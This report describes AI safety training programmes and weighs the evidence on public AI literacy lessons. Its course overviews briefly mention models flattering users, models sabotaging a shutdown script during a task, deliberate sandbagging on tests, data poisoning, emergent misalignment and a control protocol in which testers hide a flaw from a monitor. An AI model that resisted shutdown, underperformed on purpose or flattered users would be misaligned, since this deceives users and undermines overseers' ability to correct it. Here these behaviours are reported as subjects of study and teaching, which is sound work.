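The second unit covers how companies train language models. A company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company trains the first model to score well with the second. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A safety researcher can remove dangerous material from the text in the first stage or change what earns a reward in the second. A participant's summary of the 2025 course, also called *Technical AI Safety*, adds data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data, and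 a small amount can affect a model of any size.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can go wrong because people don't always prefer the truth. MATS, a research fellowship in California and London, features a 2023 paper on this problem by Sharma, Tong and colleagues in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. They found that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. Human judges sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one, and so did models trained to imitate human judges. Rewarding the answers people prefer when the aim is correct answers is the same mistake as rewarding a boat-racing program for points when the aim is to win the race.

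Evaluations, covered in unit three, test what a model can do and what it will do. One of the readings in BlueDot Impact's *Detecting danger* covers a case that shows how hard it is to test what a model will do. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that some models, while solving maths problems, had sabotaged a script meant to switch them off. Researchers at Google DeepMind then reworded the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and in their tests the models stopped resisting. Palisade later found models that resisted even after clear instructions, so anyone who read only one of these results would overestimate or underestimate the danger.

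*AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), part of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, explains that failing to make a model do something dangerous doesn't prove the model can't do it. The chapter also covers "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and "safetywashing", in which a company passes off ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, so it helps to examine its internal workings, a field called interpretability. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read from those numbers whether, for example, the model is treating a statement as true. They can also change the numbers and observe the effect on the answer. BlueDot gives two hours to practising interpretability.

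Unit five begins with AI control, an approach that assumes training has failed and the model may do harm. For example, a company might let a powerful model make 1,000 changes a day to its software but have staff to check only 20. It can have a weaker but more trusted model read all 1,000 and pass on the 20 most suspicious. To test this, testers play the part of a malicious model, hide a flaw in one change and count how often that change is among the 20. The unit also covers human attackers, who usually have to complete several steps to hurt anyone, so a defence at any one step may be enough to stop them.

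BlueDot describes itself as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and the last unit of its course is about finding a job or a fellowship.

### A sample exercise

BlueDot's participants mostly read, write and discuss, while those at ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, spend five weeks in London writing code in pairs. One of ARENA's newer exercises covers emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can start behaving badly in conversations unrelated to medicine. Experts surveyed before the finding was published hadn't expected it.

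The exercise draws on work by Soligo and Turner. As *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* explains, the effect appears even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, whereas earlier demonstrations used 32 billion. That makes it cheap enough for a classroom. ARENA has participants write automatic raters, work with specially trained models and try to steer them. A simplified version would go like this:

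1. Put the same everyday questions to the original model and to the one trained on bad advice.
2. Write instructions for another AI model to rate each answer for harm and for whether it makes sense, then check a sample of the ratings by hand.
3. Compare the numbers inside the two models and work out the average difference between them.
4. Subtract that difference from the badly behaved model while it answers, and see whether the harmful answers stop.

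The fourth step is easy to misread if participants forget to rate whether the answers make sense. For example, a model might give 40 harmful answers out of 100 before the change and only 5 afterwards, but 50 of the new answers might be gibberish. Of the 50 that make sense, 5 are harmful, so the harm rate has fallen from 40 per cent to 10. A participant who didn't rate for sense would report 5 per cent and miss that the model is now useless half the time. The researchers had the same concern about their own models, which gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work.

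ARENA also teaches participants to build their own multiple-choice test and run it on current models. They use Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ARENA's call for applicants for autumn 2026.

### Routes into the field

Students can start with a single course in an ordinary computer science degree. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) introduces Boaz Barak's course at Harvard, with an emphasis on measurement and scale. Once AI researchers can measure something, they can usually improve it, but safety is harder to measure than most things because the worst case matters. A 99% success rate is good for a program translating sentences but not for a chatbot refusing requests for help with a weapon.

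Universities with nobody to write such a course can use an existing one. The French textbook has reached more than 1,000 students through universities and other programmes, according to AI Safety Atlas' *Impact*, which also projects 7,300 independent readers a year from web traffic.

A doctorate takes several years and prepares people to lead research, but it may not teach the practical skills that safety teams want. Of the 26 people who finished the ARENA short course in June 2026, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, some in epidemiology, neuroscience or particle physics. Eight of the 26 had already worked in AI safety. Short courses therefore serve many people who are changing subject, as well as beginners.

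ML4Good (2026) offers the shortest of the residential options. It scheduled four eight-day camps in Britain and France for September and October, two technical and two on governance and strategy. Each camp had room for about 20 people, so the technical camps could take around 40 in total.

| Provider | Length and place | Places | Needed beforehand | Cost to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 30 hours, online | Groups of about nine | A basic idea of how language models learn | Free |
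| ML4Good | 8 days, residential | About 20 a camp | 10–20 hours of preparation | Travel only, with help for those who need it |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, London | About 30 | Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, plus 8 hours of preparation | Free, with travel, food and housing, but no pay |
| MATS | 12 weeks in summer 2027, Berkeley or London | About 120 offers in summer 2026 | Research potential, and coding for experimental work | Free, with travel, food and housing, and $19,200 in pay |

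MATS is closer to a first research job than to a course. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows work on their own projects, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week and present their results at the end. Many mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About 80 per cent of fellows who apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months get one. There is also a new MATS Residency, lasting 6 to 24 months, for researchers whose questions need more than a summer.

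Places are scarce. ARENA had 571 applications for its summer 2026 course, up from about 370 for the January one, and 26 people finished. The MATS fellowship had about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of its admissions. A language model screened out the weakest applicants. Many of those turned away were presumably unsuited to the work, but it's hard to believe that all of the more than 500 ARENA rejected were.

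Other people don't apply because they lack the money or time. Five weeks in London without pay is difficult for someone with a mortgage or small children, even with free food. TARA (2026) teaches ARENA's material part-time over 14 weeks, with Saturday classes in participants' home cities, so they can keep their jobs. Its possible cities for 2026 included Tokyo, Singapore, Taipei, Bangalore and Delhi, depending on demand.

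These courses also need frequent updates. ARENA's staff write that methods can become obsolete "within a matter of months". For summer 2026, they added material on AI control and a chapter on alignment science. A university that must approve syllabus changes a year ahead will struggle to keep up.

### Who pays, and what they want taught

BlueDot Impact, a donor-funded group, has raised $71 million in total, more than five times the 13 million Canadian dollars that Canada set aside for its national AI literacy initiative. The comparison is loose because BlueDot's money covers grants and several years of work.

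Fellowships are expensive because they pay fellows and rent computers for them. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow $19,200 in pay and $24,000 in computing. At those rates, a group of 120, the number of offers in summer 2026, would cost about $5.2 million before housing, meals, travel and staff. ARENA depends on Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Relying on a few donors can let a field grow quickly, but also makes it liable to shrink quickly if one of them loses interest.

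The donors and teachers also shape which risks the graduates know about. ML4Good is for people who want to reduce "catastrophic and existential AI risk", and ARENA prefers applicants who are likely to work in AI safety. Some people need to prepare for those dangers, which most public courses ignore. But a benefits office checking whether its fraud software discriminates against disabled people needs a specialist with a different background, in statistics and discrimination law. A government that leaves technical training to these groups will get experts in only some of the risks it has to deal with.

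### What governments contribute

Britain's doctoral centres come closest to a national technical programme. The Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, at King's College London and Imperial College London, took its first students in 2019 with funding from UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder. Students are funded for four years and train as a group. The centre specialises in AI that reasons with explicit models and rules, which people can inspect and sometimes prove correct. This approach is useful for software that must never break a certain rule, but it is quite different from testing a large language model, whose behaviour does not come from explicitly written rules. A newer centre at the University of York trains doctoral students in the safety of autonomous systems.

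The AI Security Institute's contributions are smaller but probably matter more to the short courses. Students can use Inspect, the same testing software the state's own researchers use, so a graduate who joins the institute already knows its tools. Jordan Taylor from the institute spoke to ARENA participants in summer 2026, and his colleague Shannon Yang gave careers advice at an earlier ARENA course. The institute also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by governments, companies and charities.

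Elsewhere, state involvement takes several forms. The table gives examples and is not a complete list.

| Country | State body or policy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | Calls for AI safety education to develop alongside AI as an academic subject |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, the country's AI safety institute since 2024 | Research and testing |
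| Japan | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2024 | Free guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2024 inside a state research institute | Research and testing |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Grants to universities for research on subjects such as bias and removing data from trained models |
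| France | National institute for AI evaluation and security, set up in 2025 | Coordinates state bodies that already test AI and protect computer systems |

Professors with research grants train specialists by hiring doctoral students, but they train them one at a time and only in the grant's topic. Japan's guides are closer to teaching material. A lecturer could build a good class around them, but someone still has to teach it. China's framework sets an aim for universities but doesn't include a syllabus or a number of student places. Chinese universities and institutes do have people who could teach the subject, since staff from Peking University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance contributed to the World Internet Conference report.

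That report doesn't show which countries have a technical course, because a seminar for regulators can also satisfy its question about safety training.

In France, a private group began training AI safety specialists about three years before the government set up its institute. ML4Good started in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a French organisation, and has since spread to other countries. The French Center for AI Safety, which produced the textbook, is also non-governmental. A ministry that wanted a national course could pay groups like these to expand, as Canada did with Amii, for much less than starting from nothing would cost.

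Safety institutes could also fix a weakness in how existing courses teach evaluations. Only one of ARENA's 26 participants in summer 2026 chose the week on evaluations as a favourite, against nine for interpretability. Participants rated their own skill in evaluations at 7.3 out of 10 afterwards, up from 3.7, but some complained that the exercises were less polished than in other weeks. They wanted to know what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, and how to judge whether a difference between two results is statistically significant. Government testers deal with both problems every week. A few of them might be able to write a good set of exercises in a month, and every course that uses Inspect could then teach from those exercises.

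### Where graduates go

MATS, which had 631 alumni by the second half of 2026, reports that three-quarters of the people who finished the programme before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. Joseph Bloom, for example, is a former participant who now leads the AI Security Institute's work on model transparency. Others have founded organisations, including Apollo Research, a London company that tests models for deception.

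The figure comes from the fellowship itself, and it doesn't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. The fellowship accepts one applicant in 18, so one would expect its graduates to do well. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 alumni survey, which probably over-represents the successful. In it, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills and 30 said it had strengthened their CV, so some of the benefit is a signal to employers.

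ARENA's published results are useful because they include unflattering details. When the summer 2026 course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before they arrived. Another six were applying for specific jobs, two of which had come about through the course. Eight more were applying more generally, five planned to apply, and one had chosen a neighbouring field. For the January course, ARENA reported four people in hiring processes and 24 who were applying or intended to apply. These counts were taken on the last day of each course, so they are weak evidence of where participants will be a year later.

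TARA did check on its graduates after a year. Nine of the 15 it tracked from 2025 (60 per cent) had found a fellowship or a job in AI safety. The group was so small that two fewer or two more would have made the figure 47 or 73 per cent. The figure also counts fellowships, which are often further training, together with jobs.

More courses won't help much if there aren't enough jobs for graduates, or if the jobs need skills the courses don't teach. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, including some in government, about the skills they couldn't find. A government planning its own training could start by asking its regulators the same question.

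### Does safety training help the companies it is meant to check?

Many graduates join the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. BlueDot Impact lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among its alumni's employers. MATS tells applicants to one of its research groups that people "often end up" at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship, and more than 40 per cent of the first group became full-time employees, according to a copy of its announcement, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*.

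Critics worry that donors and governments are paying to train the industry's workforce. ARENA acknowledges that the skills transfer easily, saying it looks for people likely to choose safety over general AI development "despite teaching skills applicable to both". In the second week, participants learn reinforcement learning, which companies use to make models more capable as well as safer. The best-known case is RLHF, which researchers interested in alignment helped to develop. OpenAI then used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Even a graduate who works only on safety may make it easier for a company to release a stronger model sooner.

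People who run the courses reasonably reply that the companies will build these systems in any case, and that people with full access to a model are best placed to find faults before release. Outside testers often get only a few weeks and limited access. They also argue that if safety-minded people refused to work at the companies, the companies would hire people who cared less about safety. Graduates also join state institutes and independent testers, which would be weaker without them.

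I would expect the balance to depend on what graduates do once they are inside, and the published figures are poor on this point.

MATS's 75 per cent figure does not distinguish between a government tester and a safety researcher at OpenAI, and it includes no breakdown of the other quarter. A graduate who joins a company to work on safety may also move later to a team that makes its models more capable. Providers could settle much of the argument by publishing each year how many graduates work at each kind of employer and in what role.

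The reply is also a weaker defence of public funding than of donations. A donor may be content if a graduate makes a company's model safer, but a government needs people who can contradict the company, which employees usually can't do in public. Britain's AI Security Institute has just over a hundred technical experts, about as many as MATS made offers to in one summer, so even a modest share of graduates would make a difference to it.

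The American CyberCorps scholarship pays for students' computer security degrees, and in return they work for the government for as long as the scholarship lasted. A government could fund places on technical AI safety courses on the same terms, and count work for a regulator or an independent testing body as service. It would also have to keep jobs open for graduates. When the US government froze hiring in 2025, some CyberCorps graduates struggled to find the government jobs they had promised to take.

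## Do the programmes change what people know and do?

Governments publish many figures on how many people start AI courses, fewer on how many finish, and very few on what those people know or do afterwards. The best evidence on knowledge and behaviour comes from researchers who have tested short lessons on pupils and paid volunteers. Some lessons work, but the gains tend to be small or short-lived, and a few also made people doubt things that were true.

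### Four levels of evidence

Enrolment is the weakest evidence that a programme works, and completion is slightly better. Showing that participants know more takes a test and a comparison with people who didn't take the course. The strongest evidence is that participants act differently, for example by ringing a relative back before sending money.

A programme can enrol many people without changing what they know or do. A million people could sign up for a course on scams, and most of them could drop out before the lesson on cloned voices. Those who stay could describe the scam correctly in a quiz and still send money when they hear a clone of their daughter's voice crying.

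| Kind of programme | Level reached | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long public courses, such as Elements of AI | Finished | Completions; learners must get half the exercises right, but this doesn't show what they knew before |
| Britain's short courses | Finished, at best | Courses delivered, which counts some people several times |
| India's cyber security workshops | Enrolled | Attendance |
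| School lessons | Enrolled | Hours required and schools taking part |
| Courses for officials | Finished | Completions, satisfaction and confidence |
| Training by European employers | Enrolled | Internal attendance records, which employers needn't publish |
| Technical fellowships | Act differently, in part | Graduates' jobs, with no comparison group |

Fellowships rank highest partly because a fellow's job is easy to look up, whereas a government can't check whether somebody hung up on a fraudster. The Canadian study of simulated respondents doesn't reach any of the levels because a language model gave all the answers.

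### What a student survey can show

Nearly everyone who started the University of Texas course finished it, and its evaluation is more detailed than most. In an end-of-course survey by Xu and colleagues, 181 students rated the importance of each part of the course from 1 to 5. The weekly live class scored 4.37, the homework 3.98 and the final ethics project 3.94. Students found the course more interesting and useful than participants had found the one-credit seminar it grew out of.

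This is good evidence that students without a technical background will stay with a full-length AI course and value it, and it can help the teachers decide what to keep. But the survey collected opinions and didn't test knowledge, so it can't show that anyone understood AI better at the end, or that they understood the week on alignment. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up. The comparison with the seminar is also limited because staff and the public could join the seminar, while the newer course was for undergraduates.

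People who attended the seminar reported gains in AI literacy, according to an earlier paper by Biswas, Fussell and colleagues (2025), but those gains were also self-assessed. Better evidence would have taken little extra work to collect, because students on the full course already answered multiple-choice questions after each lecture video. The teachers could have set 20 similar questions in the first week and again in the last, and given both tests to some students who weren't taking the course.

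### Lessons on spotting deepfakes

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) is useful to course writers because it compared five short lessons on the same task. The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to one of the lessons or to no lesson. Each person then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated. Two weeks later they judged 15 new ones. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 1,112 people in the first test and 764 in the second.

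| Lesson | Fakes spotted straight away | Fakes spotted two weeks later | Real images recognised straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the error | 65.7% | 61.5% | 81.4% |
| Practice, with right or wrong after each answer | 60.0% | 63.6% | 84.3% |
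| How AI makes images | 64.5% | 64.0% | 84.0% |

Only the two sets of tips made a statistically significant improvement to people's ability to spot fakes, and only in the first test. Researchers often report gains like these as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Geissler and colleagues' figures work out at about 0.6 for the illustrated tips and 0.3 for the written ones.

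Explaining how AI makes images had no clear effect, and people seem to need to know what to look for. The explanation was only a paragraph long, so a 30-hour course might do better, but the result should still worry governments whose public courses mostly explain how AI works.

Two weeks later, people who had seen the illustrated tips were still about five points ahead of those who had received no lesson. By then almost a third of the participants had dropped out, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The benefit probably faded without disappearing, but a larger follow-up would be needed to confirm this.

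Geissler and colleagues also conclude that the lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real photographs, but their evidence doesn't establish this. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised 80 per cent of the real images, compared with 84 per cent for those who had no lesson. The statistical test for whether such differences were small enough to ignore was inconclusive.

A small drop matters because most pictures people see are real. If somebody scrolls past 1,000 images, of which 50 are fake, then at the rates for people with no lesson they would spot 31 fakes and wrongly reject 152 real pictures. At the rates for people shown the illustrated tips, they would spot 37 fakes and wrongly reject 190 real pictures. If the drop is genuine, people shown the tips would catch six more fakes but wrongly reject 38 more real pictures.

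*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), an experiment with pictures of faces, provides clearer evidence of this side effect. Training helped people spot fakes in nine of ten conditions. But after general training, they became worse at recognising real faces in the tests for three image generators, one of them GPT-5. Training tailored to a particular generator didn't have this effect, but somebody looking at a suspicious profile picture doesn't know which generator made it.

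Results for video are slightly more encouraging. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, tested 110 people before and after giving them corrective feedback. Their accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent on one set of videos and from 59.5 to 68.2 per cent on another, so they were still wrong almost a third of the time. They missed fewer fakes and were no more likely to reject real videos. Because the same people were tested twice, practice may explain some of the gain.

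### Lessons on trusting chatbots less

A small trial in Estonia, which is giving many of its older pupils a version of ChatGPT, tested whether a warning stops pupils from trusting it too much. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly, while the other only introduced it. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, four with a correct answer from ChatGPT and four with a wrong one, and could accept or reject each answer.

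Pupils who had read the full text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (d = 0.25). They also rejected 37 per cent of the right answers, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, and this difference was significant (d = 0.78). The text seems to have made them warier of ChatGPT in general, without making them much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

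With only 36 pupils, the trial would usually miss any effect that wasn't large. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.25 would take about 250 people in each group. Puppart and Aru cite three earlier experiments in which a disclaimer or short text reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, but they note that these studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently. A warning might therefore still help a little, but this can't be assumed, and a test that includes only wrong AI answers would miss the harm of people rejecting correct ones.

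A longer workshop in France, in which pupils practised with a chatbot, had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at one school. Seventy-six of them attended the two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, where they tried prompts, judged the answers and revised their questions. Two days later, all 116 worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

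The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 67 per cent for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others (d = 0.80). Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

This is evidence that teaching can change what pupils do, at least for two days. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop mostly taught pupils to use AI well. Clerc and colleagues didn't measure whether pupils checked facts elsewhere, noticed flattery or decided not to use AI at all, which are closer to AI safety.

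Effects in larger experiments can be tiny. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, a fixed text and a set of links as ways of helping people in three countries deal with false claims. The published statistics imply about 1,100 people in each group. Only the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, with an effect size (d) of about 0.1. This means a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would do better than a randomly chosen person from the untreated group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot had no effect. All three methods made people slightly less willing to share false claims, by a similar amount.

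Help from a chatbot may also wear off, or even leave people worse at judging claims on their own. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims much better while talking to an AI system, but their accuracy without it fell over the four weeks. A government that tested them only during the conversation would have missed this decline and called the programme a success.

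### Feeling informed and being informed

The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt significantly better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they relied on its wrong answers almost as often as the other pupils did. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the science problems (0.01 and 0.04). A ministry that surveyed either group would have learned very little about what the pupils could do.

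It is much easier to change how people rate themselves than how well they judge a claim. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. They rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. The effect size (d) was almost 0.6, about six times the improvement in judgment in the three-country experiment, though the lessons were different, so both results could be accurate.

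One reason for the gap is that a course teaches people new words. Somebody who has just learned what "hallucination" means knows more than before, and can easily feel better protected. People who believe a fake photograph usually never find out, so this confidence is rarely corrected. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 79 per cent of real videos and 72 per cent of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both. Hashmi and colleagues found that people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points across the tests before and after feedback.

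Tests that stick closely to the lessons can mislead too. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed small groups of trainees on a robotics programme that included AI. The trainees improved significantly on the end-of-unit quizzes but not on two general tests of AI literacy. The groups may have been too small to show a modest gain. Other possible explanations are that the trainees learned the quiz answers without being able to use them elsewhere, or that the general tests covered the wrong things.

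However, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) found that both interactive simulations and plain text raised people's scores on some AI topics. Knowledge may also protect people. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who knew more about chatbots were better at finding the right answer when a chatbot misled them. But the researchers measured that knowledge and didn't teach it, so these people may have done better because they were more careful or better educated.

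### People who know less are keener on AI

Across seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, generally found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. Most people expect the reverse. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

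In one of them, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). For every ten extra questions a student got right, their rating was about half a point lower. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less about AI were also more likely to prefer it to a human for a range of tasks. The correlation was about 0.3, so knowledge accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in that preference.

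People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. They were more likely to find it magical, and people who felt that way wanted to use it. But for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, people who knew more were keener on AI.

If understanding AI makes it seem less magical, a government that wants both caution and adoption has a problem, because a good course could reduce demand for some of the products it promotes. A company that teaches the public has an even stronger reason not to dispel the impression of magic. According to the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), presenting AI as magical can encourage adoption but may also lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

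Given the reversal, an educated public might use AI less as a friend or counsellor and more for calculation, which many safety teachers would count as success. A government could then judge a course by whether people choose suitable uses for AI, instead of treating every increase in use as progress.

This finding supports only limited conclusions. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew, and they say researchers still need to test the effect of teaching them. Their 25-question test also included items that have little to do with AI safety, such as the purpose of a security standard for payment cards. And AI has improved greatly since the students saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing, so knowledgeable people may now have better reasons to use it.

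### A parallel from phishing

In most of these studies, people judged things on a screen knowing that some would be fake or wrong, whereas fraudsters give no warning. A large hospital trial published in 2025 tested people at work without warning. It concerned phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link, so it is only a parallel to AI safety education.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. The hospital system sent them ten different fake phishing emails, roughly one a month to each person. In four randomly chosen groups, staff who clicked the link saw a training page, either fixed or interactive. Those who clicked in a fifth group saw only an error message.

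Across the ten emails, an average of about 13.8 per cent of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups. The 1.7-point difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. In the untrained group, under 2 per cent clicked on an email about an Outlook password, and 31 per cent on one about holiday policy. Without an untrained group for comparison, a manager who sent the holiday email first and the password email last would have credited the training with a large drop in clicks.

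Few people paid attention to the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. People who had finished an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish training.

A public AI course may well do better than the hospital's lessons. Those lessons reached only people who clicked, usually about a tenth of staff in any month, and interrupted them at work. Someone who signs up for a course on AI scams presumably wants to learn. The advice can also be simpler, because a person who always rings back on a known number doesn't have to detect a cloned voice.

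Other differences suggest that public programmes would do worse than the hospital's training. Hospital staff could get fresh training each month, whereas most citizens will take a course once. It is also harder to think clearly during a fake call from a grandchild in trouble than when reading a fake email about the dress code. The hospital's compulsory annual security course is more like many governments' online courses, and staff who had completed it recently were no less likely to click on a phishing link than those who had done so long before. Ho and colleagues didn't assign that course at random, so this is weaker evidence than the main trial.

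### An evaluation a government could run

Any government with a new public course could test it by using a lottery to decide who takes it first, as Canada could while it gradually releases its course. Suppose the course lasts 90 minutes and covers scams, chatbot errors and privacy. Applicants take a short test, and the lottery gives half of them a place now and the other half, the comparison group, a place in seven months.

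Both groups take a second test a week after the first half takes the course, and a third six months later. Each test should use new examples. The tests should also include real photographs and correct chatbot answers, and count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise people who had learned to distrust everything would get full marks.

The behavioural measure would be a practice scam. Applicants agree at the start that they may receive harmless test messages during the next six months, but they aren't told when. Three months after the course, everyone in both groups gets the same text on the same day, supposedly from a relative with a new phone who needs money. The evaluators record who replies and offers to pay, who ignores it and who contacts the relative on a number they already have. They also send a genuine reminder from the library or community centre, to see whether the course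 has made people ignore real messages. Nobody pays anything, and participants learn the truth straight away. People who might find the message distressing, such as the recently bereaved, should be able to opt out.

An independent team should publish its plan in advance and compare everyone who won a place, including those who never turned up, with everyone who didn't. Comparing only those who finished would repeat the problem with the interactive phishing lessons.

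The sample size depends on the smallest effect the government wants to detect. At the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one), comparing test scores requires about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Comparing the shares of people who fall for a scam requires about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² people in each group, where p₁ is the share in the untaught group and p₂ the share in the taught group. The last column allows for 30 per cent of people dropping out, close to the 31 per cent that Geissler and colleagues lost between their two tests.

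| Effect to detect | People in each group | Total to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, d = 0.37, the average for media literacy training that Geissler and colleagues used | 115 | 330 |
| Test scores, d = 0.1, as in the three-country experiment | 1,570 | 4,500 |
| Victims fall from 14% to 10% | 1,030 | 2,950 |
| Victims fall from 13.8% to 12.0%, as in the phishing trial | 6,000 | 17,000 |

A sensible government would plan for the last row. If half of the winners never attend, a course that helps those who take it by four points will produce an average difference of only two points between the groups. The evaluation would then need more than four times as many people as it would to detect a four-point difference. Drawing lots between libraries instead of individuals would be easier to organise but would need a larger sample, because people who use the same library tend to be alike.

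Seventeen thousand people is a lot for a university experiment but under 2 per cent of the million students Canada wants to reach. A pilot with a few hundred people should first measure how many fall for the practice scam without any teaching. If almost nobody does, the message is too obvious and the main trial would need a more convincing one.

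## Does teaching people take the place of protecting them?

Most lessons that researchers have tested make people only slightly harder to fool, so a government that offers only lessons leaves most of the danger in place. Critics say many governments are doing roughly that. A course is cheap, few people object to it, and a minister can announce how many people took it. A binding rule can take years to pass, needs inspectors, and gives companies a reason to lobby against it. A government may therefore choose the course and leave people to protect themselves from systems they cannot see or control.

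If a delivery app suspends a courier's account, a course on AI might help the courier guess that software made the decision, but the company still wouldn't have to explain it. A law can require an explanation. Uruguay's 2025 law on platform work, which Adams and colleagues single out for praise, entitles workers to a written explanation of any automated decision that affects their working conditions, including suspension. It also guarantees self-employed platform workers the right to bargain collectively.

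The worry that teaching people will replace protecting them predates AI courses. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) discuss it in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, using cases such as climate change, obesity and plastic waste. They are behavioural scientists who did much of their own research on helping individuals choose better, and they now think it was a mistake to expect this to solve social problems. They give the analogy of a slum landlord who blames tenants' illnesses on poor hand-washing. Soap may help a little, but the tenants need sanitation and safe water, which housing rules can force the landlord to provide. They argue that companies have long promoted individual fixes while lobbying against regulation. An AI company that supplies a free course on careful prompting may also draw attention away from regulation, whether or not it intends to.

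### What governments have chosen

AI literacy is the strongest area in the Global Index, with 106 of 135 countries active. Far fewer have written protections. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on children's rights in AI in 55 countries, with evidence that 27 were implementing them, and labour protection frameworks in 39 countries, with evidence that about 18 (46 per cent) were implementing them. By contrast, 51 of the 71 countries with an AI literacy framework also had a literacy programme.

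The contrast is sharpest at work, where 72 countries have a framework for retraining people and 39 have one for protecting them. Europe has 25 countries with each kind of framework, while the rest of the world has 47 with one for retraining and only 14 with one for protection. Europe's balance is largely due to EU law, because Adams and colleagues counted EU regulations as labour and children's protections for the 20 or so EU countries they assessed.

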